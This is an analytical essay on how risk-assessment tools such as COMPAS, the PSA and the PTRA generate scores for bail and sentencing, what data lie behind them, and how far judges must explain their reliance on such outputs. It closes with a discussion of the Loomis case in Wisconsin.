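# Explaining AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions: Reasons, Access to Data, and the Power to Override

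## What a judge receives from a machine, and the data behind it

Judges in a growing number of courts see a computer system's output before making some of their decisions. The most established example is bail in the United States, where a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial often has a score that estimates how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again. Other judges see similar scores at sentencing. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some have also used language models, which generate text, to summarize documents or draft parts of a judgment. *Machine output* means everything such a system gives the judge, whether a score, a category, a summary or a draft. A *recommendation* is a machine output that points to a particular decision, such as release or detention.

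The central claim in this debate is that judges must be able to say why they followed or rejected an AI tool's output, because otherwise the parties cannot challenge the decision. On this view, judges need access to the data behind the output as well as an explanation of it. Opponents reply that a tool that has tested well needs no such scrutiny, or that a judge with independent grounds for the decision has already given the parties what they need to challenge it.

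Both sides use "the data" as a single term for at least four different things, which are easiest to tell apart by following one score from the case file to the judge.

### From the file to the score

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend or miss court. Northpointe, which later became Equivant, first developed it in 1998. Its use at the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin made it the standard example in legal writing. Northpointe's 2012 manuals describe the scoring in enough detail to trace how a score is calculated, though the current version may differ.

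A probation officer or other staff member first collects facts about the person being assessed. Some come from official records of the current offense and criminal history. The rest come from the person, who fills in a questionnaire or answers questions in an interview, according to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for agencies considering the product. The company concedes that both sources can contain errors, so its software looks for careless or defensive answers and flags the 5% to 10% of people whose responses seem most suspect.

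The software then turns the entries into a raw score. For general recidivism it uses 25 items and a linear equation, which in outline looks like this:

raw score = (weight 1 × item 1) + (weight 2 × item 2) + … + (weight 25 × item 25)

The result is a raw score, such as 0.30, which a judge cannot interpret on its own. The software therefore compares it with the scores of a reference group, which Northpointe calls a norm group. Northpointe ranks the group's scores from lowest to highest and divides them into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the cut-off points for one norm group of 7,381 people from prison, jail and probation. On the general recidivism scale, the seventh decile ends at 0.20 and the eighth at 0.40, so a person with a raw score of 0.30 is in the eighth decile. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10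 as high, so this person is rated high risk. A raw score of 0.15 would have put the same person in the seventh decile, which is rated medium.

The label depends on the comparison group as well as the person. Northpointe offered eight reference groups (men and women separately, each in prison or on parole, in jail, on probation, or all combined), and the agency that buys the software selects one. If the seventh decile ended at 0.35 in another group, the person with 0.30 would drop to "medium" although no fact about him had changed. Northpointe's guide warns that if the reference group happened to consist of very violent offenders, a low decile would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence. Agencies can also move the bands, so a "high" label reflects local policy as well as a measurement. The company's example is a rural agency that starts the high band for violence at 7 instead of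 the default 8, while a city might consider 9.

The decision-maker receives a bar chart. The sample sheet in Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment* has one bar each for violence, recidivism and failure to appear, followed by bars for matters such as criminal associates and substance abuse. Staff may have changed the risk level before the decision-maker sees it, because of circumstances the software could not detect. Northpointe told agencies to expect this in 8% to 15% of cases.

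A decile is a rank, not a probability, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offense. Measuring how often people at each level reoffend requires following a group of them over time. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did this for people on probation and found new arrests among 16.9% of those rated low risk, 32.7% at medium risk and 53.8% at high risk. Nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest during the study.

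The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, needs no interview. Its developers took the factors from the current case and the criminal record, and Stanford Law School (2019) quotes their finding that adding interview questions did not improve the predictions. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the initiative that maintains the tool, lists nine factors and the points each one adds. Four of them make up the score for missing court: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and an older missed hearing. The software converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. It does the same with seven factors for any new arrest, and it uses five factors to decide whether to raise a flag for violence. To avoid mistakes, APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff from calculating the scores by hand. It also requires them to include the result for each factor in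 every report.

The PSA also separates prediction from recommendation. Each locality must write its own table, a "Release Conditions Matrix", that matches scores to conditions of release. If these tables differ, judges in different counties can receive different recommendations for people with identical scores.

In the US federal courts, the law requires pretrial services officers to collect and verify information about each defendant and to recommend release or detention to the judge. One of their aids is the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which uses eleven items to sort people into five categories. In *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, a September 2024 article from the courts' own administrative office, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp report that officers now complete it before the judge decides in about 82% of cases, up from half in 2014. They point out that officers who complete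 it don't necessarily rely on it, and officers have long been hesitant to use it. In 2023 officers recommended detention in 65.5% of cases. The judge may therefore receive a recommendation that the score shaped heavily, slightly or not at all.

### Three kinds of tool

COMPAS, the PSA and the PTRA are all statistical scores. Researchers studied past cases, picked out the facts that were associated with reoffending or missed hearings, and gave each a weight that stays the same until somebody revises it. A person with the list of weights could check the arithmetic on paper, which is why the PSA counts as an interpretable model, one simple enough to follow from inputs to output without a second tool. COMPAS also uses simple arithmetic, but outsiders have difficulty checking it, mainly because its owner treats the software as a trade secret.

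Machine-learned predictions also arrive as a number or a category, and to a judge they can look just like a statistical score. But software finds the rule behind them by searching past cases for patterns, and that rule may have thousands of interacting parts. *AI for Judges*, a policy brief (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021), describes the extreme case, the neural network, which passes the inputs through many internal layers of calculation. The more layers it has, the harder it becomes to determine which factors decided the result. Publishing the network's weights would satisfy a demand for openness, but a judge could learn little from them. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt wrote in 2023 that some of the risk assessments in use were capable of machine learning and that they expected this to become more common.

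A judge may get prose from a language model, such as a summary of the evidence, an answer to a legal question or a draft paragraph. The text can contain reasons that read like a judge's own, although it was not produced from a fixed list of factors.

### Four kinds of data

A defense lawyer who asks for "the input dataset" behind a score could mean any of the following.

*Case inputs* are the facts about this person that somebody entered into the system, such as two prior convictions or no missed hearings. *Training data* are the past cases the developers used to derive the weights or the rule. The *reference group* is the population against which the software compares a person's score to classify it as low, medium or high. *Validation data* are cases with known outcomes that researchers use to test how often the system is right, and for whom. These should be different cases from the training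 data, because a rule looks more accurate than it is when tested on the cases used to derive it.

| | COMPAS, general recidivism | PSA | PTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case inputs | Official records and the person's own answers | Nine factors from the current case and the record | Eleven items, among them criminal history, employment and education |
| Training data | Presentence and probation intake cases, with any arrest within two years as the outcome | About 750,000 past cases | Between 185,000 and 215,000 defendants released from 2001 to 2007 |
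| Reference group | One of eight groups, which the agency selects | None; a fixed table converts points to a scale | None; the score corresponds to one of five fixed categories |
| Validation data | For example, 2,328 presentence and probation intake cases | Separate studies | 114,827 defendants released in fiscal years 2016 to 2022 |

According to APPR, the PSA's developers had 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the others the records were incomplete or the person had stayed in detention. Detained people cannot skip a hearing or commit a new offense in the community, so their cases provide no data on the outcomes a bail tool predicts. The PTRA's data likewise come from people whom judges had released.

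Validation results usually come as a single figure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly selected person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly selected person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Northpointe reported values from 0.68 to 0.71 for its general recidivism scale, and Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp found 0.707 for the PTRA when they counted any failure on release. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a tool can score fairly well even if most of the people it ranks highest do nothing wrong, particularly where failure is rare. In the federal data, only 1.64% of released defendants failed to appear or absconded.

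Different parties hold these four kinds of data. The probation or pretrial service normally holds the case inputs. The defendant knows what he told the interviewer and is often best placed to spot a wrong entry, if he sees the entries. The PSA's rules require the report to show them. In the federal system, the American Bar Association's *Shedding Light* (2021) found that disclosure of how the PTRA applied to a particular defendant varied between districts, officers and even defendants.

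Training data usually stay with the developer, which may be a company (COMPAS), a philanthropic foundation (the PSA) or the courts' own administration (the PTRA). The vendor also holds the reference group's scores. The agency that selected the group knows which one it is, but a judge may not. Validation data belong to whoever ran the study, often the vendor or a state agency, and others usually see only a summary table. The judge and the defendant have the most immediate need to question a score, but they generally have direct access only to the case inputs and, at best, published accounts of the rest.

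Private ownership does not by itself determine how much outsiders can see. *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a profile from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, lists the PSA as proprietary, but anyone can look up the tool's points online.

### Where courts use these tools

Courts in the United States commonly use risk scores at the bail stage. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp report that about two-thirds of the counties in a survey published in 2021 used a pretrial risk assessment tool. The federal courts still use one, the PTRA, which the U.S. Courts web page *Pretrial Risk Assessment* described in September 2026 as an aid to officers who recommend release or detention. New York City has its own tool, which draws on an interview and eight factors. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *How well does CJA’s pretrial release assessment work?*, review more than five years of its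 use and let readers try out the scoring.

Beyond bail, some courts consult risk scores in probation and sentencing decisions, and parole boards use them too, according to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023), a guide for the Federal Judicial Center, the education and research body of the federal courts. Courts elsewhere have experimented with systems that calculate the average sentence for an offense. Language models are the newest of these tools, and judges have mostly adopted them individually. Two early examples come from a labor court in Cartagena, Colombia, in 2023 and a Dutch court in Gelderland in 2024.

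Some of the systems people discuss do not exist yet. In a 2024 research proposal, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp suggested replacing the PTRA's single score with three, for missed hearings, dangerous offenses and other new arrests, each using between 13 and 19 factors. A fully automated judge, which would hear and rule on a case with no human involved, is further off. Developers have either not finished such systems or not made them accurate enough, and none of the tools described above has the power to decide anything. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet that Montana's courts distribute, states that the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion". A judge still signs the order and has to account for it.

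## Why judges must give reasons, and what a reason about a machine output contains

Judges had to give reasons for their decisions long before courts used algorithmic scores. In Europe the duty comes from two guarantees of a fair trial, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Neither article mentions reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice have both held that a fair trial includes them. In the United States the duty often comes from statutes. Ashley Deeks writes in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that federal judges, for example, must state in open court why they chose a particular sentence. Victoria Hendrickx, in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (2024), calls the duty a crucial part of the rule of law and says scholars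 have not studied it much.

### What the duty requires

The Strasbourg court enforces only a modest minimum. In judgments of December 1994, it held that judges must answer arguments that could decide a case, but need not answer every point a party raises. How much they must write depends on the kind of decision and the circumstances. They may reject an argument by implication if the context makes the rejection clear, and they can sometimes endorse a lower court's reasoning. The court has even accepted that a convicted person who attended every hearing may understand the outcome well enough without explicit reasons. But it finds a violation when judges ignore evidence in their judgment that was crucial to convicting or acquitting someone. In 2008 the Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body, recommended much more, including simple language and reasons free of contradictions.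 Its opinion is not binding, and neither European court has adopted it as the standard.

Because the Strasbourg minimum depends on what the parties argue, the duty to give reasons does little to protect a party who has no access to the case inputs. Suppose a risk score at sentencing counts another man's conviction against the defendant, and the judge imposes a prison term mainly because of the score. If the defense lawyer points out the error, the judge has to respond, since the argument could decide the case. But if the lawyer never saw the inputs, or never learned that there was a score, he cannot make the argument, and a judgment that doesn't mention the error may still meet the minimum.

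Reasons help the losing party decide whether to appeal, and on what point. They also restrain the judge. If she has to write down why she is sending a man to prison, and knows a higher court may read it, she has less room to act on a hunch or a dislike.

Courts and scholars often add that people accept decisions more readily when they can read the reasons. This effect is welcome, but acceptance is a poor test of whether the reasons are good. If it were the only test, a fluent but false explanation of a score would do as well as a true one. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticizes writers on automated decisions for often confusing legitimacy, meaning the entitlement to decide, with public acceptance.

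Legal systems also differ in how good the reasons have to be. European law imposes a *formal* duty, under which a judgment must contain reasons but a reviewing court does not ask whether they are correct. Brazil and Mexico impose a *substantive* duty, which requires more detailed and robust reasoning. A judge might satisfy a formal duty by merely reporting a score that nobody contested, but under a substantive duty would probably have to explain why the score deserved any weight. A drawback of the stricter rule is that parties in Brazil and Mexico frequently appeal only because they disagree with the reasoning.

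### The argument, premise by premise

The case for making judges explain machine outputs has three premises:

1. A party can challenge a decision only if the judge states its grounds.
2. A machine output on which the judge relied is one of those grounds.
3. A judge cannot state a ground that she cannot assess.

A judge who relies on a machine output must therefore be able to assess it and explain how she did so, because otherwise part of the decision cannot be challenged.

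The claim about challenges is too strong as a general statement, but it is close to true for machine outputs. People do appeal against decisions with thin reasons or none, by arguing that the evidence cannot support the result. In its case law on defendants who sat through their hearings, the Strasbourg court assumes that they can work out the grounds for themselves. But nobody in the courtroom observes the software's calculation, so without reasons a party cannot discover what went into the output. If COMPAS rates a defendant high risk when another reference group would have made him medium risk, he could listen to his whole hearing and never find out.

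Whether an output counts as a ground of the decision depends on how far the judge relied on it. A score that changed her decision from release to detention is plainly a ground, and a score that she read and rejected is at least something she had to deal with. A score that confirmed what she already thought is harder to classify. She may not know whether she would have been as confident without it, and if she says it played no part, nobody can check. It seems safer to treat an output as a ground whenever the judge saw it and reached the result it pointed to, unless she gives other reasons that are sufficient on their own.

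Most of the dispute is about the third premise, that judges cannot state what they cannot assess. Taken literally, this is false, since anyone can write down that a tool rated a man high risk. Judges also rely on experts whose work they could not repeat. A judge who accepts a DNA match has usually never run the test, but she can ask how the laboratory handled the sample and how often the method goes wrong, and the defense can cross-examine the analyst. She can assess a ground for her decision without reconstructing the calculation behind it, but she must know enough to decide how much weight it deserves and to defend that choice.

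In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Ignacio Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. The system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not told why a family had a high score, and the authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. These reviewers were not judges, and an explanation might not have stopped them, but it would have given them an obvious reason to object if it showed that dual nationality had raised a family's score.

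An official can sometimes check an output without knowing how the system produced it. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, a commentary on an American ruling about agencies' use of language models, recommends that agencies use these models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate their work. A clerk can compare a summary with the documents it summarizes without knowing how the model works. A risk score is harder to check because no document contains the right answer, but the judge can check whether the inputs are true and how often people with the same score went on to miss court or reoffend. The argument therefore supports access to the case inputs and validation data more strongly than it supports an account of the model's internal workings.

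### Agreement needs reasons too

The argument for giving reasons applies to a judge who follows a tool's recommendation as well as to one who overrides it, even though following it may seem to need no explanation. A defendant jailed because the judge agreed with the tool has the same need to know why as one jailed because the judge disagreed with it. Requiring written reasons only for overrides would also make agreement quicker for a busy judge, which would give recommendations a weight that no legislature had given them.

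The difference between an inadequate and an adequate reason is easiest to see in an example. Imagine a bail hearing in which a tool rates a man at 5 on a six-point scale for missing court, and the county's table recommends release under supervision. An inadequate reason would be:

> The tool says high risk, so I order supervision.

An adequate one, with invented figures, might read:

> The tool rated the defendant's risk of missing court at 5. I have seen the entries behind that score. He was in hospital on the date of one of the two missed hearings, and without that entry his score is 4. In this county, only about a quarter of people with a 4 missed a hearing. I give the score some weight because he missed the other hearing only three months ago and has not explained it. The county's table still recommends supervision at 4, and I follow it.

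The defense can respond to the second version by disputing the remaining missed hearing, asking where the figure of a quarter comes from, or arguing that a risk of that size does not justify supervision. Against the first version, it can only say that the tool is wrong, without knowing in what respect. If the judge had released the man without supervision, she could have kept most of her reasons and would only have had to explain why the recent missed hearing did not worry her.

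The judge could write the adequate version without understanding software, but she needed the entries, a recalculated score and a local validation figure. Without access to these, even a conscientious judge could not write such a paragraph.

### Explanation and justification

The sample reasons mix explanation, which is an account of how the score came about, with justification, which is an account of why the result is acceptable in law. A judge can have either without the other. She might accurately explain that a score went up because of the defendant's postcode and still have no good reason to rely on it. She might also justify supervision from his record alone, without knowing how the tool works.

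Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of the act whether or not they moved anyone. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that explainability is the wrong thing to demand. It holds that a proper explanation needs motivating reasons, which the approximate accounts that current methods give of complex models cannot provide. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply. The article concludes that a justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) also argues that these methods do not yield reasons, because a reason presupposes a decision-maker with recognizable concerns and beliefs, and a black-box model has neither. It recommends treating their results as causal accounts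 and warns that users who mistake them for reasons may rely on the system too much.

This distinction suits courts fairly well, because the duty to give reasons is mainly a duty to justify the decision. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges must reveal what really moved them or may offer any reasons they believe support the result. But a justification that relies on a score includes a factual claim, such as that this man is more likely than most to miss court. To defend that claim, the judge needs evidence that the data entered about him are true and that the tool works for people like him. Data and explanation are part of the evidence for the justification, so a judge who relies on the score cannot dismiss them as a separate technical matter.

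Suppose the judge does not rely on the score. The man had missed his last three hearings and had told the police he was leaving the state, so she would detain him with or without it. It is not obvious that she should have to say anything about the tool.

American practice with federal agencies gives some support to letting judges leave their use of AI out of their reasons. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* predicts that a court reviewing a regulation is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI, provided that the regulation is supported by evidence, responds to the significant comments and makes sense on its face. A court might look closer if something outside the regulation suggested that the agency had relied on AI too heavily. If appeal courts treated judges the same way, a judge's good grounds would remain good even if a machine had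 pointed to the same result. The parties could contest every ground the judge gave, which is what the duty to give reasons is meant to let them do.

The judge's grounds may be less independent than they look. She reads the same record that supplies the factors for the Public Safety Assessment. If she writes that the missed hearings and the score both favor detention, she has counted the missed hearings twice. If she saw the score first, it may have affected how she read the file.

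A reasonable compromise is for the judge to disclose that she received the score, give grounds that are sufficient without it, and state that she would have reached the same decision without it. She would then not need to explain how the tool works. Nobody can verify what she would have done, but the parties can test whether the remaining grounds support the decision. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues similarly that people must be able to explain high-stakes decisions in general, but can do so without referring to the AI, even when an opaque system has supported them. He adds the condition that the system must not largely replace the decision-making and reduce people to checking its outputs. A judge who starts from a recommendation and looks for reasons to agree comes close to violating that condition.

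### Opaque judges and accurate machines

A common objection is that human judges are opaque too. Nobody can observe a judge's thinking, and she may well decide on instinct and find the reasons afterwards. The English judge Lord Mansfield supposedly advised against giving reasons at all, because the judgment would probably be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong. On this view, the law applies a double standard if it accepts this in people but demands more of machines.

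Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes this argument about science. Koskinen held that scientists can make public everything that other scientists need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters replies that this is false if "everything" includes an accurate account of what went on in the scientists' minds, because irrelevant features can influence human classifications without anyone noticing. People still have rational grounds for trusting human classifiers, so full transparency about the inner process cannot be a condition of trust in either people or machines.

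It seems wrong to demand a complete account of how a model works, since courts have never had such an account of a judge. They require a judge to give reasons that others can check against the evidence and the law, and those reasons can pass or fail that check even if she thought of them afterwards. A risk score comes without such reasons, so the judge must supply them, because only she has the authority to do so. The law also subjects judges to public hearings and appeals, which do not automatically extend to a vendor's software. Hendrickx adds that algorithms operate and generalize on a different scale. A faulty weight in a tool affects everyone the tool scores, whereas one judge's odd habit affects the people who come before her.

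Another objection is that a record of accuracy gives judges good enough grounds for relying on a tool. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Buijsman cites London, who argues that where doctors do not understand the underlying causes, preferring explainable systems to accurate ones harms patients because some diseases go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma likewise hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results, but they require more for reliability than a good test score. A system designed to detect criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it tested well, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

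As Deeks recounts, the administrative law scholars Coglianese and Lehr think that American agencies can generally satisfy the courts by showing that an algorithm performs as intended and serves a justified objective. Danielle Citron disagrees because she thinks judges cannot meaningfully review a decision without seeing the rules that produced it.

Buijsman accepts accuracy as the standard but argues that it should apply to the final decision, which depends on how people use the output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a system that was itself right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Those with a system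 that was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. Both results show that a good tool does not guarantee good decisions. Whether explanations would improve those decisions is a separate question, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available typically don't give people what they need to rely on a system appropriately.

Medicine is also a poor comparison for judicial decisions. A clinical trial can show that a drug makes patients better, which is the purpose of giving it. A validation study can show how often people with a given score miss court, but no study can show that a one-in-four chance is enough to detain someone, because that is a question of law. Patients can also normally refuse a drug, unlike defendants facing detention. And the objection depends on a level of accuracy that the tools do not yet have, as the New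 York arrest figures for COMPAS show.

Even a judge convinced by the accuracy argument would need data showing how the tool had performed, on whom and how recently. Krishnan, another critic Buijsman discusses, argues that people can detect discrimination without any explanation of the model, as long as they have access to the distribution of outcomes. The two sides therefore disagree much more about explanation than about validation data, which both need.

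### How much a judge should have to write

Hendrickx raised the possibility of a more robust duty to state reasons in 2024 and has since worked it out in detail. She proposes that judges who use these systems give two sorts of reasons. *Pragmatic* reasons concern the judge's own use of the system. She would have to state:

- whether she used a system, which version, and whether it is proprietary;
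- why she chose it, and what limitations or biases it is known to have;
- at what stage she used it, from the first reading of the file to the writing of the judgment;
- whether the output served as background, shaped part of her reasoning or went into the judgment word for word;
- whether it changed her initial view, and what she did to check it.

*Technical* reasons concern the system itself, including its design, purpose, training data and measured performance. Hendrickx would always require a general explanation of how the system works and, where necessary, an explanation of the particular output. She uses existing court guidelines, above all UNESCO's, as a model for the pragmatic part. She finds that European data protection and AI law do not fill the gap.

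Hendrickx doubts whether any of this is feasible. Judges seldom have technical training, and she expects they will never know enough to explain a complex model fully. Methods for explaining models produce approximations, which can be inconsistent. Longer judgments may hide the points that decided the case, and documenting every use of a tool may take up the time it saved. She also worries that responsibility would shift from the companies that build the systems to the judges who use them. She leaves open whether more explanation is the right answer, and considers an alternative in which courts keep thorough records of how a system came into use and what people did with it, so that others can review the whole process.

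Her doubts apply mainly to the technical reasons. A judge can say in a sentence whether she opened a report before or after reading the file, but she does not know how a vendor selected its training cases. Most technical information is the same in every case, however, so a court administration could publish it once for each tool and judges could refer to it. The judge would then have to write only about the entries for this defendant and the weight she gave the result. Some items on the pragmatic list seem excessive for a routine bail hearing, where requiring a dozen disclosures would probably produce standard paragraphs that nobody reads.

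Deeks is more optimistic about what judges can achieve. She argues they should demand explanations from the developers of these systems, and that their demands would shape what developers build. Courts would develop what she calls a "common law of xAI" (explainable AI) case by case. A judge might want to know how a model works overall, while a defendant needs to know why it gave him a particular score, so the rules could differ for each. Deeks thinks judges have their own motives to insist on explanations. They must justify their sentences, they do not want a higher court to reverse them for using a flawed tool, and unreliable sources of guidance damage the courts' standing. But the fear of reversal will be weak wherever appeal courts check only whether a judgment contains reasons.

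Deeks also acknowledges that explainable systems can be expensive to build and may be less accurate. Buijsman, writing seven years later, notes that empirical studies have failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which weakens the worry about accuracy. Developers also resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets. Deeks answers that courts can issue protective orders, which allow confidential disclosure.

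In 2019 she found it puzzling that criminal courts had not begun to insist on explanations. She suspected this was because the methods were new, scrutiny of the tools had only just begun, companies kept information secret, and judges may have lacked the confidence to use an explanation if they got one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson had come close to insisting in the case of Eric Loomis, when she wrote that the ordinary duty to explain a sentence includes making a record of a tool's strengths and limitations.

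## Loomis and Walls: sentencing with scores that could not be fully examined

In the early hours of February 11, 2013, somebody fired shots from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Police later tried to stop the car, and Eric Loomis, who was driving it, briefly fled. Prosecutors believed he had also been driving during the shooting, but he said he drove the car only afterwards. He faced five charges and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious ones, fleeing an officer and operating a car without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

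The judge who sentenced Loomis to six years in prison gave as one reason a COMPAS assessment whose calculation neither the judge nor Loomis could examine. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explained why the court found no violation of his rights and under what conditions judges could continue using such scores.

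### The score at the sentencing hearing

After the plea, a corrections officer prepared a presentence report, the background file that a judge reads before sentencing, and attached the COMPAS assessment. The assessment's three scores, for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism, all indicated high risk. The report also included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge, Scott Horne, that the high scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence.

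The state later attached part of the hearing's transcript to its filing in the U.S. Supreme Court, Schimel and Tseytlin's *Brief in Opposition*. Horne spoke mostly about Loomis's history and his role in the crime. Loomis had left prison only two months before the shooting, had a long record, and had twice lost his supervised release. Horne thought he was minimizing his role in a crime that could have killed bystanders. The judge did not mention COMPAS until near the end, when he said it identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending.

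The score probably didn't decide whether Loomis went to prison, since every recommendation Horne read out included confinement. Even the defense had asked for a year and a half. The Department of Corrections had recommended a year and a half on one charge and two to three years on the other, before any increase for repeat offending. The score could more easily have affected the length of the sentence. When Horne explained the terms he had chosen, he said they reflected the risk Loomis posed to the public as well as the seriousness of the crime.

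Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and in January 2015 his lawyer called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist trained in COMPAS. Thompson testified that the court did not know how the software compared Loomis's history with that of the reference group, or even whether that group, which affects the risk category, came from Wisconsin, New York or California. He did not object to corrections departments using COMPAS to plan budgets and choose treatment programs, but he thought judges could easily be "swayed" by the bar charts and overlook what was particular to the defendant. The prosecution called no witness to rebut him.

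Horne refused the request. He said that he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. According to *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015), he had said at an earlier hearing that Wisconsin judges were regularly trained to use COMPAS to choose between prison and community supervision. The presentence report warned against this use.

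### Three claims and why they failed

Loomis argued that the use of the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis's first argument was that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and could not check the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe kept the weights and the method of calculation secret. His main precedent was the U.S. Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Gardner v. Florida*. A jury had recommended life imprisonment for Gardner, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a presentence report with a confidential section that the defense never saw. The leading opinion concluded that Gardner was denied due process because the sentence rested, at least in part, on information that he "had no opportunity to deny or explain". In 1989 Wisconsin's Court of Appeals applied the same principle to lesser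 penalties.

Bradley called the comparison imperfect because Loomis had received the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had been arrested twelve times before and returned to custody at least five times while on parole. Loomis could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the scores were mistaken.

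Schimel and Tseytlin read *Gardner* even more narrowly. They pointed out that the case had produced seven opinions and no majority, and that in 1997 the Supreme Court described its holding as a narrow one about secret evidence in death penalty cases. They argued that *Gardner* did not apply when the defendant had seen everything the sentencing judge had seen.

The two sides disagree about what was wrong in *Gardner*. If the problem was that the judge knew something the defendant did not, Loomis had no complaint, because Horne did not know the weights either. If the problem was that the defendant could not answer information used against him, Horne's ignorance made matters worse, since nobody in the courtroom could have noticed a mistake. The phrase "deny or explain" fits the second reading better. However, Loomis had more information than Gardner did, and Rosenberg, his lawyer, exaggerated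 when he likened the COMPAS report to a presentence report that discloses only its final recommendation.

The majority's answer protects a defendant against wrong case inputs, but not against a wrong weight or an unsuitable reference group. It may not even cover all the inputs. The 21 questions concerned fixed facts about criminal history, but Northpointe's guide, which Bradley cites, explains that the scores also make limited use of factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse. Thompson, however, had testified that the bars for general and violent recidivism depended only on current age, age at first offense and criminal history. So the court never established what had gone into the scores.

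At the same hearing, Horne also sentenced Loomis in a separate case for selling prescription drugs, and treated it as an aggravating factor that someone had died as a result. Rosenberg recounts that this was wrong, that the state conceded the point, and that Horne changed the sentence in that case. The defense could correct him because he had stated the supposed fact aloud, but nobody at the hearing would have known if COMPAS had given too much weight to one of Loomis's answers.

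The second claim was that Loomis had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS describes groups. Thompson argued that even if juries convicted 95% of defendants who went to trial, no court could skip a trial on the ground that a defendant was 95% likely to be guilty. Bradley agreed that due process would be in question if the score were the determinative factor. She also quoted the corrections department's example of how the violence scale can mislead. In it, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failed supervision scores medium or high without ever having committed a violent offense. But she held that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge a fuller picture of the individual, and that judges, like corrections staff, remain free to disagree with it.

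This claim seems weaker than the one about accuracy. Any prediction about a person draws on what similar people have done. Horne was also generalizing, though without figures, when he inferred from Loomis's failures on supervision that Loomis would probably fail again.

Loomis's third claim was that COMPAS took his gender into account. He contended that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state replied that it only compared men with other men. The court could not settle the point because the method was secret, and it decided that it did not need to. Bradley reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women on average, including gender makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the courts. The court also found that Loomis had failed to prove that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not argued that the tool violated the separate guarantee of equal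 protection. Under that guarantee, the Supreme Court had once struck down a law that set different ages for men and women to buy beer, even though its defenders offered statistics to support it.

### Limits and written cautions

The court approved the use of COMPAS with conditions. Judges may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

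Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and add five cautions:

- Northpointe treats COMPAS as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
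- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Its developers designed it for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

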